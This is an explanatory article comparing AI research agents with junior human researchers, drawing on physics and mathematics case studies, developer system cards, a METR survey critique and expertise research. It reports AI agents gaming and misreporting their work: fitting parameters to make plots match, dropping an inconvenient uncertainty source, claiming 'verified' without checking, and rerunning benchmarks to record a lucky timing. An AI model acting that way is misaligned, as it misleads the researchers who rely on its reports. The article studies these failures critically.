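# AI research agents compared with junior human researchers

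## What it means to compare a research agent with a junior researcher

A research agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to read papers, write code, run experiments and report on them. A junior researcher is a person who does research under direction, such as an intern, an early PhD student or an entry-level employee. Scientists and AI companies often describe agents as junior researchers. The description can mean that an agent's work is about as good as a student's, that it has the same kinds of flaws, or that the agent will lose its weaknesses over time as students do. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

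### Research agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text, which depends on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A model can write the code for an experiment, but to run it the model needs a harness, which is software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results as text. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share human researchers' taste in ideas, describes a simple harness. The model reasons in writing, names one action, receives the result, and repeats this for at most 20 steps. At each step it can record a plan, search a collection of papers, rewrite its draft, condense its history into notes, or submit a finished proposal and end the run.

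Agents that take on whole projects need more tools. The research agent in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns a research question into a full report. It searches the literature, forms hypotheses, writes training scripts with proper controls, runs them, analyzes the logs and retries failed experiments.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one such loop. A single agent worked for about ten weeks on improving an image-recognition model of an unusual design. On each pass, the agent reads its research log, looks up earlier work if the tools allow it, and proposes one change with a written reason. It edits the code, checks the change against the computing budget, logs the plan and submits a job to a computing cluster. Its turn then ends. When the job finishes, the agent logs the score with a short interpretation.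 It keeps the change if the score beats the best so far. Otherwise, it undoes the change and begins another pass.

The log is there because a model can see only its context, the text it is currently processing, which is lost when a session ends unless something saves it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The usual remedy is to keep notes in files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory in which Claude can create, read, update and delete files that outlast the session. Research projects already accumulate notes, code and logs, and these can serve as an agent's memory.

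A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of updating them continually, and notes that any adaptation must therefore come through the model's input. An agent normally runs its hundredth experiment with the same weights as its first, but with more information in its input.

### Junior researchers and their supervisors

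The Council of the European Union sorted researchers into four profiles in a 2023 recommendation. First-stage researchers work under supervision until they have a PhD or equivalent experience. Recognised researchers have the doctorate but little independence yet. Established researchers develop their own research, attract funding and lead a group. Leading researchers are recognised by their peers as leaders of a field. *Boost Your Research Career*, a guide from the EU's researcher support network EURAXESS, gives doctoral candidates, junior research engineers and research interns as examples of first-stage researchers.

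The same recommendation describes research technicians, who also normally work under supervision. They apply methods and use equipment, often with a high level of skill. A technician can do excellent work for thirty years without anyone expecting them to choose the laboratory's next question. People do tend to expect that of a doctoral student eventually, and the word "junior" implies the same expectation, although the Council warns that its profiles are not necessarily stages on a career path. Someone who calls an agent a junior researcher when "technician" would fit the evidence equally well is therefore also predicting that the agent will eventually choose research questions.

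Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the work of the company's staff changes with experience. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. The range runs from execution to research judgment. Execution means carrying out research work whose goal and measure of success someone else has set. Research judgment means deciding what to work on, which results to trust, when there is enough evidence and when to change course.

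Research taste is the part of research judgment used to pick promising questions and experiments before anyone knows how they will turn out. *rTaste* (2026), a test of agents' early-stage judgment, defines it in almost the same way, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems, also counts the interpretation of results as taste.

A supervisor normally supplies the judgment that a junior researcher lacks by choosing the question, setting the limits and the standard of success, and warning when an idea looks like a waste of months. In *Research Taste Exercises*, the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah suggests that people list their ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10. The rating is a quick substitute for truly testing an idea, which often takes several months.

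Agents get similar help. Safdar and Saadeldin recorded every human intervention in their project, and most were things a supervisor would do. People wrote the brief, which set the question, constraints and budget. Partway through, they gave the agent access to the literature. They also pointed out that progress had flattened, asked for bolder ideas, offered five example directions, and decided when to stop. The agent chose each experiment and interpreted each result. An agent under direction may still make many judgment calls, so a fair comparison has to record which were made by people and which by the agent.

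### Six phases of a research project

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a way to keep that record in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. Its entries are too broad for this purpose; one task listed for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks in the work of a leading AI company and grouped them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

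In a hypothetical project that illustrates the phases, a small group trains language models to solve school mathematics problems and has a month of computing time.

*Decide* covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. The group has three ideas and chooses to test whether a model learns more if it trains on easy problems before hard ones. That choice requires judgment because no calculation can settle it, and specifically taste because the group must make it before seeing any result.

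*Design* produces research ideas and specifications. The group will train some models on problems sorted from easy to hard and others on the same problems in shuffled order, then give all of them the same test. Somebody has to define "easy." It could mean that the solution is short or that an earlier model usually got the answer right, and the two definitions might lead to different conclusions. Choosing a definition takes judgment, while filling in the rest of the specification is execution.

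*Build* means code and datasets, and here it is nearly all execution: one script to sort the problems, another to train the models, and checks that both work. The one part that takes judgment is suspecting, without being asked, that some of the test problems may also be in the training data, which would inflate the scores. Deleting them then takes a few lines of code.

*Run* covers the training runs and the machines they run on. The group trains five models for each ordering, each from a different random starting point, and someone watches for crashes and restarts whatever fails. This work is execution, unless a run behaves so strangely that someone must decide whether to trust it.

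The project could go wrong at the *analyze* step without anyone noticing. The models trained on sorted problems score 62% on average and the others 58%. Computing the averages, checking the spread across runs and drawing the chart are execution. But the models trained on sorted problems saw the hard ones last, and most of the test problems are hard. Perhaps the gradual ordering did nothing, and a model does best on whatever it saw most recently. Training a third set of models on the easy and medium problems shuffled together, followed by the hard ones, could help to separate the explanations. If these models also reach 62%, the gradual ordering has probably added little. Thinking of the rival explanation and deciding that it deserves another week of computing time are judgment, while training the extra models is execution.

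*Communicate* covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. Writing clear paragraphs about a settled result is execution, but the group needs judgment to choose between the claim that putting easy problems first helps and the narrower claim that finishing on hard problems helps.

Every phase therefore requires judgment, though Decide requires the most. An agent or a student could carry out every specified step of this project correctly and still report a false conclusion. Epoch AI also rates each of its tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it, which helps describe a division of labor. At 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction and a person makes the decisions. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, people have little or no part in it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective.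 It also warns that future systems might make progress in ways unlike human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered.

### Three claims in one comparison

The *level claim* is that an agent's output on given tasks is about as good as a junior researcher's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly defines an automated "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition covers what the system can do, but not its typical mistakes or its prospects.

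The *profile claim* is that an agent has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as a junior researcher. Supervisors rely on this pattern all the time. If a student hands in careful code and a sensible chart, the supervisor guesses that the student also looked at the data, and doesn't check. That guess is based on experience with people, who tend to have certain skills together. If agents can have some of those skills without the others, the same guess is unsafe, even when an agent's work is just as good on average.

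The *development claim* is that an agent's judgment will mature as a junior researcher's does. A supervisor who accepts this claim has a reason to spend an hour explaining why an experiment was a poor choice, rather than five minutes correcting it.

The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 10. They compare a student with an agent in their first year on a project and again two years later. The agent keeps the same weights, but by the second comparison it has two years of saved notes to draw on.

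| Skill | Student, first year | Agent, first year | Student, two years on | Agent, two years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Searching the literature | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Choosing what to test | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Spotting a result that is wrong | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Knowing when to change course | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
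| Average | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |

In the first year, the student and the agent both average 5 on tasks that draw equally on all six skills, so the level claim holds for those tasks. The profile claim fails because the agent is strongest where the student is weakest. The development claim also fails, because although the notes have helped the agent with procedure, its three judgment scores have barely changed while the student's have all risen.

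Even the claim that an agent is as good as a junior researcher depends on the choice of tasks, and is incomplete without naming them. The agent would score 7.3 to the student's 4.3 on tasks that need only the first three skills, but 2.7 to the student's 5.7 on tasks that need only the last three.

With other numbers, the comparison would fail in different ways. An agent could have the same profile as the student but score exactly double in every row, or it could begin with a strange profile and still gain judgment year by year.

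The development claim is also ambiguous, because "the agent" can change in more than one way. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, distinguishes changes to an agent's saved state, such as its notes, from changes to the model's weights, and allows for both together. Changing the weights requires further training, which needs a signal of what counts as better. The most convenient signal is a checkable reward, one that a program can compute, such as a passed test or a measured speed. The invented project has a checkable reward for whether the sorting script works but none for whether the question was worth a month of work.

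A laboratory can also replace its agent when a developer releases a new model. The new agent may have much better judgment, but the laboratory's own experience and feedback may not have contributed anything to it. This is more like hiring a stronger intern each year than watching one intern mature.

### Evidence that would bear on each claim

A test of the level claim gives agents and junior researchers the same tasks under the same limits, and has graders score the work without knowing whose it is. Isolating the skill in question helps. In Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, the model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, does the programming, so a model with good ideas isn't marked down for programming poorly. The model's result is the amount of computing the human expert's experiments used to reach a given score,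 divided by the amount the model's experiments used to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much gets a 2. Because this benchmark compares models with experts, it provides only indirect evidence about the level claim, and a direct test would need to use junior researchers instead.

Testing the profile claim requires separate scores for many skills, from the same agents and the same people. Junior researchers differ from one another, so the comparison should check whether an agent's pattern of scores falls within their normal spread. The tests must also cover the judgment rows of the table, which are the hardest to score. Epoch AI contrasts retraining one small model, a typical test task, with running five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. *rTaste* shows one way to score a piece of judgment. Agents read a recent paper, propose five inexpensive experiments,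 predict the outcomes and choose among them. The study then compares the predictions with the results of every experiment.

Testing the development claim requires following the same agent over time, since a single round of scores cannot test it, however detailed. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes the basic form of such a test, which measures whether an AI system gets better at a task through repeated attempts, typically by managing its context while its weights stay the same. Showing that an agent's judgment matures would require more, because a student who has learned from one project makes better choices on the next, where the old answers no longer apply. A convincing study would give an agent a series of different projects with a supervisor's feedback on each, then give a new project to both that agent and an identical one with no notes. If the two make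 equally good choices, the first agent has learned nothing from its experience that carries over to new projects.

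## Who uses the comparison and what they saw

### Terence Tao and the mediocre graduate student

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao tested OpenAI's newly released o1 model on a hard problem in complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers. With plenty of hints, o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas on its own and made some significant mistakes. Tao wrote that the experience was roughly like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted the line on September 15, and it soon went viral. o1 is far behind current models, so the remark is mainly interesting for how Tao corrected it.

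Tao first amended his post to compare o1 to a "static simulation" of a graduate student. He apologized for suggesting that a single level of competence could describe real students, who improve as they study. The next month, in an interview with *The Atlantic* reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), he said he had not meant that o1 matched a graduate student in every respect. He was thinking of a research assistant who does the tedious calculations after someone else has had the idea.

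Even at that job, o1 needed a lot of steering. Tao gave it a problem he already knew how to solve, along with a hint. o1 didn't use the hint, and the approach it tried instead failed. When Tao pointed this out, it followed his instructions reasonably well, then got stuck again. It found none of the clever steps, though it could do the routine ones.

Tao also explained why he has more patience with students than with models. A student who fails completely at a task can still learn from the failure. A model may accept a correction and then return to the approach that didn't work, and a new session retains nothing from the last one. He guessed that his feedback to one model might make up 0.00001 percent of the training data for the next.

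These corrections leave only a level claim about assistant work, based on one mathematician's trials. Tao rejected the development claim outright. He also doubted the profile claim, because he thought people and AI learn and solve problems so differently that it made more sense to give them different work.

By March 2026 Tao was much more enthusiastic. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), an account of his remarks at a conference, quotes him as saying that AI is "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because it now saves more time than it wastes. He was using it to search the literature, write code, make plots, run calculations and check whether an approach was worth pursuing. Because testing an idea that failed now took little time, he could try "crazier things". OpenAI sells the models he was praising, but its account includes his reservations. He found them useful as assistants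 but not as peers, and warned that a weak step can be hard to spot in a polished argument. He also expected that as routine problem-solving became easier, the scarce skills would be choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result.

The two remarks, made eighteen months apart, describe different models rather than one student's progress, since o1 learned nothing in that time and newer models replaced it. Tao had also found more jobs to hand over. Most of them were execution, although checking whether an approach is worth pursuing comes close to judgment.

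### A second-year project in physics

Tao had tried o1 on separate problems. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, supervised an agent through an entire research project, using Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. He then described the project in an essay that Anthropic published.

Schwartz chose a problem suited to a second-year doctoral student. In his department, first-year students in theoretical physics mostly take courses. Second-year students begin research on projects with established methods and a clear endpoint, so success is nearly certain and their adviser can easily spot errors. From the third year on, students choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes discover that the original question was a mistake. Schwartz thought that models could already handle the coursework,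 and he reasoned that a model that could not finish a second-year project would certainly fail at anything later. That inference is fair, since later projects involve much of the same technical work. Success is harder to interpret, because an agent could finish such a project without a second-year student's other abilities.

The project concerned the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. A number called the C-parameter describes the spray's shape, and physicists have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. The theory of the strong nuclear force should predict those frequencies, but the usual approximations give nonsensical results at a kink called the Sudakov shoulder. The task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz was confident he could do the calculation himself.

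He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then supervised Claude under rules that let him give it written instructions and pass along other models' work, but not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan, and the models merged the best parts. Claude then split the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages. It saved the results of each task in a separate file and summarized each stage, so it could look up earlier work that no longer fitted in its context.

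The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours, and even this part needed supervision. After 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, Claude said it was ready for the second. It quickly got an old simulation program working, but then struggled with simple factors of 2 when comparing the simulation with the theory.

By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and the plots matched what Schwartz expected. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors behind the mismatch.

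After a couple of days of repairs, Claude reported no further mistakes when Schwartz asked it to check. He then asked for a plot of the uncertainty in the prediction that included three standard sources. Claude dropped one source because its effect seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked excellent, and Schwartz concluded he would have to check every step himself.

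The worst error was in the paper's central factorization formula, which splits a difficult prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. All the later results depended on this formula. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the mistake at first, then spent hours confirming it. Correcting it took only a short instruction, which named the faulty part and told Claude to derive it again from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated what depended on it.

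Claude also didn't identify which checks would test its results, so Schwartz had to name the standard ones, such as comparing the new formula with simpler calculations in cases where they should agree. Each check exposed errors in the equations or the code, as it would have with a student. Schwartz estimates that a student who didn't know how to do a check might need two weeks, but Claude needed only a brief instruction and about five minutes.

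Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini review the calculations. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. Agreement among all three was a good sign that a result was correct but didn't guarantee it, since in a few places all three had missed terms that Schwartz found himself.

The paper came out on January 5, 2026, after 110 drafts. It contains a new factorization theorem and predictions that experiments can test, and Schwartz reports that other physicists are using it. According to the acknowledgments, Claude did all the calculations, and Schwartz conceived and directed the project and validated the work. Schwartz concludes that models had reached the level of a second-year student.

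The published paper supports that verdict on Claude's level if the standard is what a second-year student produces under an expert's supervision, but the three-day draft does not. Without Schwartz, Claude would have submitted a paper with a wrong central formula. A student's first paper usually depends heavily on a supervisor too, but this one needed a supervisor who could spot an error that three leading models had failed to correct.

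Schwartz's observations count against the profile claim. He says he would also have checked everything a new student did, but no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. A student normally produces a polished draft after months of work, when many of the mistakes have had time to surface, so polish gives a supervisor some evidence that the work is sound. Claude's draft was just as polished before anyone had found its mistakes.

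Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a second-year student and three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. Working with a student would therefore have taken many months longer than working alone, which supervisors accept because the student becomes a better physicist. With Claude the project took two weeks, roughly six to eleven times faster than working alone, but Claude's weights were the same at the end as at the start. Schwartz did keep a file of standing instructions for Claude, including an order never to skip steps in a calculation. He found that such files helped a little with Claude's habit of saying "verified" when it had not checked, but not enough.

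Schwartz says models lack "taste". He considers them very creative but without a sense of which paths might be fruitful. His project barely tested this, because he chose the problem himself and knew it was solvable. The failures he recorded were mostly in deciding which results to trust, a different part of research judgment. He bases his view of taste on wider experience, including other physicists' projects with AI, in which he thinks people still had to point the models toward interesting problems.

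He also expects models to reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoctoral researcher by about March 2027. He gets this date by extending a trend in which GPT-5 reached the first-year level in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached the second-year level in December. The two models come from different companies, so even if the trend continues, it does not describe the progress of any single agent.

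### Claude on Anthropic's career ladder

Anthropic makes a similar comparison with its own employees, who progress from assigned tasks to assigned goals and finally to choosing problems themselves. By its account, Claude had progressed most of the way to the last stage by mid-2026. It could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In engineering, people still had to give it a goal but no longer had to give it a method. Large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals in both engineering and research.

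Anthropic gives an example of Claude working toward a set goal. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

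Measurements also support Claude's place on the ladder. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although a Claude model judged success. Anthropic separately tests how much Claude can speed up training code and how well it picks the next step in an investigation.

An unnamed employee compared Claude directly with a junior researcher. Claude had produced some results in one to two days with very little help, and the employee would have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had done the same. This is about as clear a claim about the level of an AI agent's work as anyone has made, because it concerns a particular piece of work and comes from someone who knows what to expect of junior colleagues. However, it is a single anecdote that the company chose to publish.

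A career ladder also implies a particular mix of skills, however, because managers usually give an open-ended goal only to employees who have shown they can do a set task and report on it accurately. Anthropic's own examples show that Claude does not fit this pattern.

Anthropic described several failures of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, in its system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. One user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It noted a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. Another user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepted two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident answers that contradicted each other, and it made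 the simple request that settled the question only after the user told it to test.

A careless or overeager intern might do something like this once, but Anthropic describes these as recurring problems, including "strange choices beyond what would be seen from a human" researcher or engineer. The company picked the examples to illustrate the model's limits, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. They are still good evidence against the profile claim, because the same model could finish long, difficult tasks that few beginners could manage.

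The system card also has some bearing on the development claim, since a supervisor who corrects a junior researcher's habits expects them to improve. Several employees had been working full-time on these problems for months, and Anthropic did not believe that more persistent feedback or better prompting would generally resolve them.

### Could Claude replace an entry-level researcher?

Anthropic has also asked its staff whether a model could take over an entry-level researcher's job. The question matters to the company because its safety policy once used full automation of that job as a threshold for stricter safeguards.

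Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an early version of the survey. Seven members of the technical staff each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and took notes on what it did well and badly. None believed it could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. Six estimated that it raised their productivity by between 15% and about 100%, with a median of 25%. Four of the seven attributed most of the gain to Claude Code, the tool around the model, rather than to the model's improvements over its predecessor.

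Anthropic later surveyed staff about two stronger models, with somewhat different questions. The entries below for Claude Opus 4.6 combine survey answers with answers from follow-up messages.

| Model | Staff surveyed | What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | Completely automating a junior machine-learning researcher | None thought it could |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the model's tools | At first, 11 called it unlikely; after follow-up, 15 did, and 1 never answered directly |
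| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Replacing an entry-level researcher or engineer, either now or after three months of work on the model's tools | 1 thought it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance after three months |

METR, an independent evaluation group, found serious faults in the survey on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought replacement was impossible and someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box. The form's title and opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could have nudged people toward low answers.

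The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied a more capable model. Some may have found it harder to defend such an answer in conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting that person as a no. METR's earlier experiments on developers' productivity also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

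METR still agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests. METR's criticisms are of the Opus 4.6 survey, but the one about sample size applies even more strongly to the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, which involved seven people. Anthropic did not hold follow-up conversations about Mythos Preview, though it said it expected such conversations to lower the numbers, as they had before.

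Even a perfect survey on replacement would be an awkward test of whether a model is at a junior researcher's level. A job includes everything an employee does, so a model could match junior researchers on most specified tasks and still be unable to replace one. The reasons staff gave are more informative than the counts. Compared with an entry-level employee, they found Mythos Preview weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, verifying its work, following instructions, exercising taste and reasoning about evidence. People who describe agents as junior researchers usually mean that the agents lack judgment, but Anthropic's staff were describing judgment they already expect of a new colleague.

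Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judges, mainly from daily use of the model, that it is not close to substituting for the company's research staff, especially the senior ones. Its weaknesses are milder than those of some earlier models, but it still often states guesses as facts when they would be easy to check, and exaggerates how complete its work is. It also sometimes repeats actions that are not working. METR tested the model before its release and found its result impressive in a contest to train a small language model quickly. The model performed below expert level on the tasks that required the most judgment, which were open-ended research and the evaluation of conceptual arguments. An expert is a higher standard than a junior researcher, so these results show that the model's abilities are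 uneven more clearly than they show how it compares with a junior researcher.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI used the comparison to set a goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he believed the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company had judged this by its own metrics. OpenAI's definition of the intern covers only well-defined tasks under human direction, so the milestone is a claim about the agent's level of execution, and an agent could meet it without any research taste.

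The announcement included measurements of how OpenAI's research staff use agents. By mid-August, they were using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for less total time than the staff had worked. The change shows how quickly agents became part of the work, but it measures time, not achievement. A researcher who kept three agents running for a full workday would add three agent-workdays to the total even if all the agents' results were useless.

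A drop in researchers' requests for help from one another is a better sign that the agents do useful work. Several teams at OpenAI held regular office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but researchers with a broken experiment have little reason to stop asking people for help unless the agents' answers are good enough.

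OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Every category grew between January and August. Writing code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the tokens, the small units of text that models produce.

That fraction is weaker evidence about judgment than it might seem, because planning would take up few tokens even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, whereas its code may run to thousands of lines. More usefully, OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

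The company also measured how often people had to step in. An AI classifier reviewed tasks that researchers had given to agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Like Schwartz's paper with Claude, those successes were the joint work of a researcher and an agent.

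OpenAI gives no matching figure for people, so it is unknown whether a human intern would need less help. A supervisor might easily correct an intern once in a day's work, and the company's definition allows for human direction anyway. The classifier's results also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. These probably include much of the work where judgment matters most, since it is often unclear for weeks whether an exploratory project was worth doing.

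Two months before the announcement, The Information reported from a conference in Seoul that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would choose GPT-5.6, the company's latest model at the time, over a human research intern for most tasks. As a working researcher, Brown is a good person to ask, but also works for the company that makes the model. The preference supports the claim that the model works at the level of an intern on most of the tasks Brown would assign one. It may also reflect the model's speed, cost and round-the-clock availability.

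The same article warned that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be in short supply. Offering few internships could be sensible if the only aim were to get a summer's work done. But companies also hire interns to find and train future researchers, and preferring GPT-5.6 for this summer's tasks is not evidence that it would develop as an intern does.

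## How people learn to judge research: practice and feedback

Whether the development claim is reasonable depends partly on how people learn to judge research and how much they improve. Much of the evidence comes from studies of chess players, firefighters and nurses, whose successes and failures are easier to see than those of researchers.

### Recognizing familiar patterns

Early research on expertise focused on chess, where ratings measure skill. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed many more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. The master had an ordinary memory but could recognize familiar groups of pieces.

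Chase and Simon estimated that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, and that strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them. A familiar pattern brings a good move to mind, so the master does not have to calculate every possibility. Simon later described all skilled intuition in this way, with a cue in the situation calling up a memory that contains the answer.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein accept Simon's description in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition was excellent, most famously commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders thought of only one plan, not the two that Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if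 they couldn't fix it. A researcher who glances at a chart and immediately suspects a bug may be doing something similar.

Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser extended this research to science in 1981 by asking people to sort textbook physics problems into groups. Undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course tended to group the problems by the objects in them, such as springs or sloping surfaces. The experts grouped them by the principle that would solve them, such as conservation of energy. Goldwater and colleagues (2021) likewise concluded that experts stand out for using causal principles without being prompted, and suggested that this habit helps them notice useful analogies.

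The experts in the 1981 sorting study were eight advanced PhD students. Price and colleagues (2021) note in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* that some earlier comparisons also counted graduate students as experts. The same person can therefore be both an expert at textbook physics and a junior researcher. A textbook problem has a known solution, and its author has already removed most of the irrelevant information. According to Physics Today's *How to become a successful physicist*, studies of puzzles and simple textbook problems cover only a small fraction of how scientists solve problems. An agent that matched the PhD students at sorting would have matched their expertise in physics, but the test would not have measured their research judgment.

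### When experience produces good intuition

Recognizing a pattern helps only if the pattern reliably predicts what will happen. Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues available at the time of a decision are related to its outcome. The expert must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback.

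Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but at first could not explain how. Interviewers went through specific cases with them and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies and had soon found out which of their suspicions were correct.

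Stock picking fails the first condition. If traders could predict from public information that a share would rise, they would already have pushed up its price, so even decades of experience would teach them very little. A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players lose many hands they play well, but good decisions improve their chances, so they have something to learn.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, so that experience tends to correct mistakes. He called it "wicked" when feedback is missing or misleading, because experience can then strengthen a false belief. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician examined their tongues with unwashed hands, and many soon fell ill because he had infected them.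 Each new case made him more confident in his intuition.

Something similar could happen in a laboratory whose head gives the best students and the most computing time to the projects that look most promising. Those projects will succeed more often than the others even if the head has no ability to pick good ideas. The head may then reasonably, but wrongly, take the long list of successes as evidence of good taste.

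Even without this distortion, choosing research projects meets the two conditions poorly. A researcher completes few projects, and each may take months or years to produce results. Usually nobody carries out the projects that the researcher rejected. Success also depends on luck, colleagues and funding. The environment may not stay regular either, because a question that was promising five years ago may since have been answered or become irrelevant.

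Other parts of research provide much better feedback. An error in a calculation often produces an obvious contradiction, and a faulty program may crash within seconds. This difference may help explain why a 1992 review by James Shanteau, summarized by Kahneman and Klein, found good evidence of expertise among physicists, mathematicians and astronomers but poor performance among experienced college admissions officers and personnel selectors. A senior physicist who runs a research group does both kinds of work, choosing students and proposals as well as doing physics. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some parts of a job but not others, and they think it is normal among professionals.

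In Kahneman's first experiment on faulty intuition, he and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two textbook authors, how many participants various studies needed. The experts knew the relevant rules but chose badly when they relied on intuition. Kahneman and Tversky recommended calculating the number instead. Experience may have taught the experts little because a study with too few participants often gives an unclear result, which a researcher can blame on many other things.

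Confidence is not a reliable sign of good intuition. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on whether the available information forms a consistent story, even if that information is weak. A researcher with twenty years of misleading feedback could feel just as sure as one whose feedback was good.

### How many projects would it take?

A calculation shows how little a researcher can learn from project outcomes alone. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two projects, one of which is better. Flipping a coin would pick the better project half the time, while a researcher with some taste picks it 60% of the time, a valuable advantage over a career. How many choices would it take to distinguish this researcher's choices from coin flips?

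The answer depends on how much certainty is needed. A common standard in statistics allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference from the coin when none exists, counting differences in either direction. It also requires an 80% chance of detecting the researcher's skill if it is real. The number of independent outcomes needed, *n*, is then approximately:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

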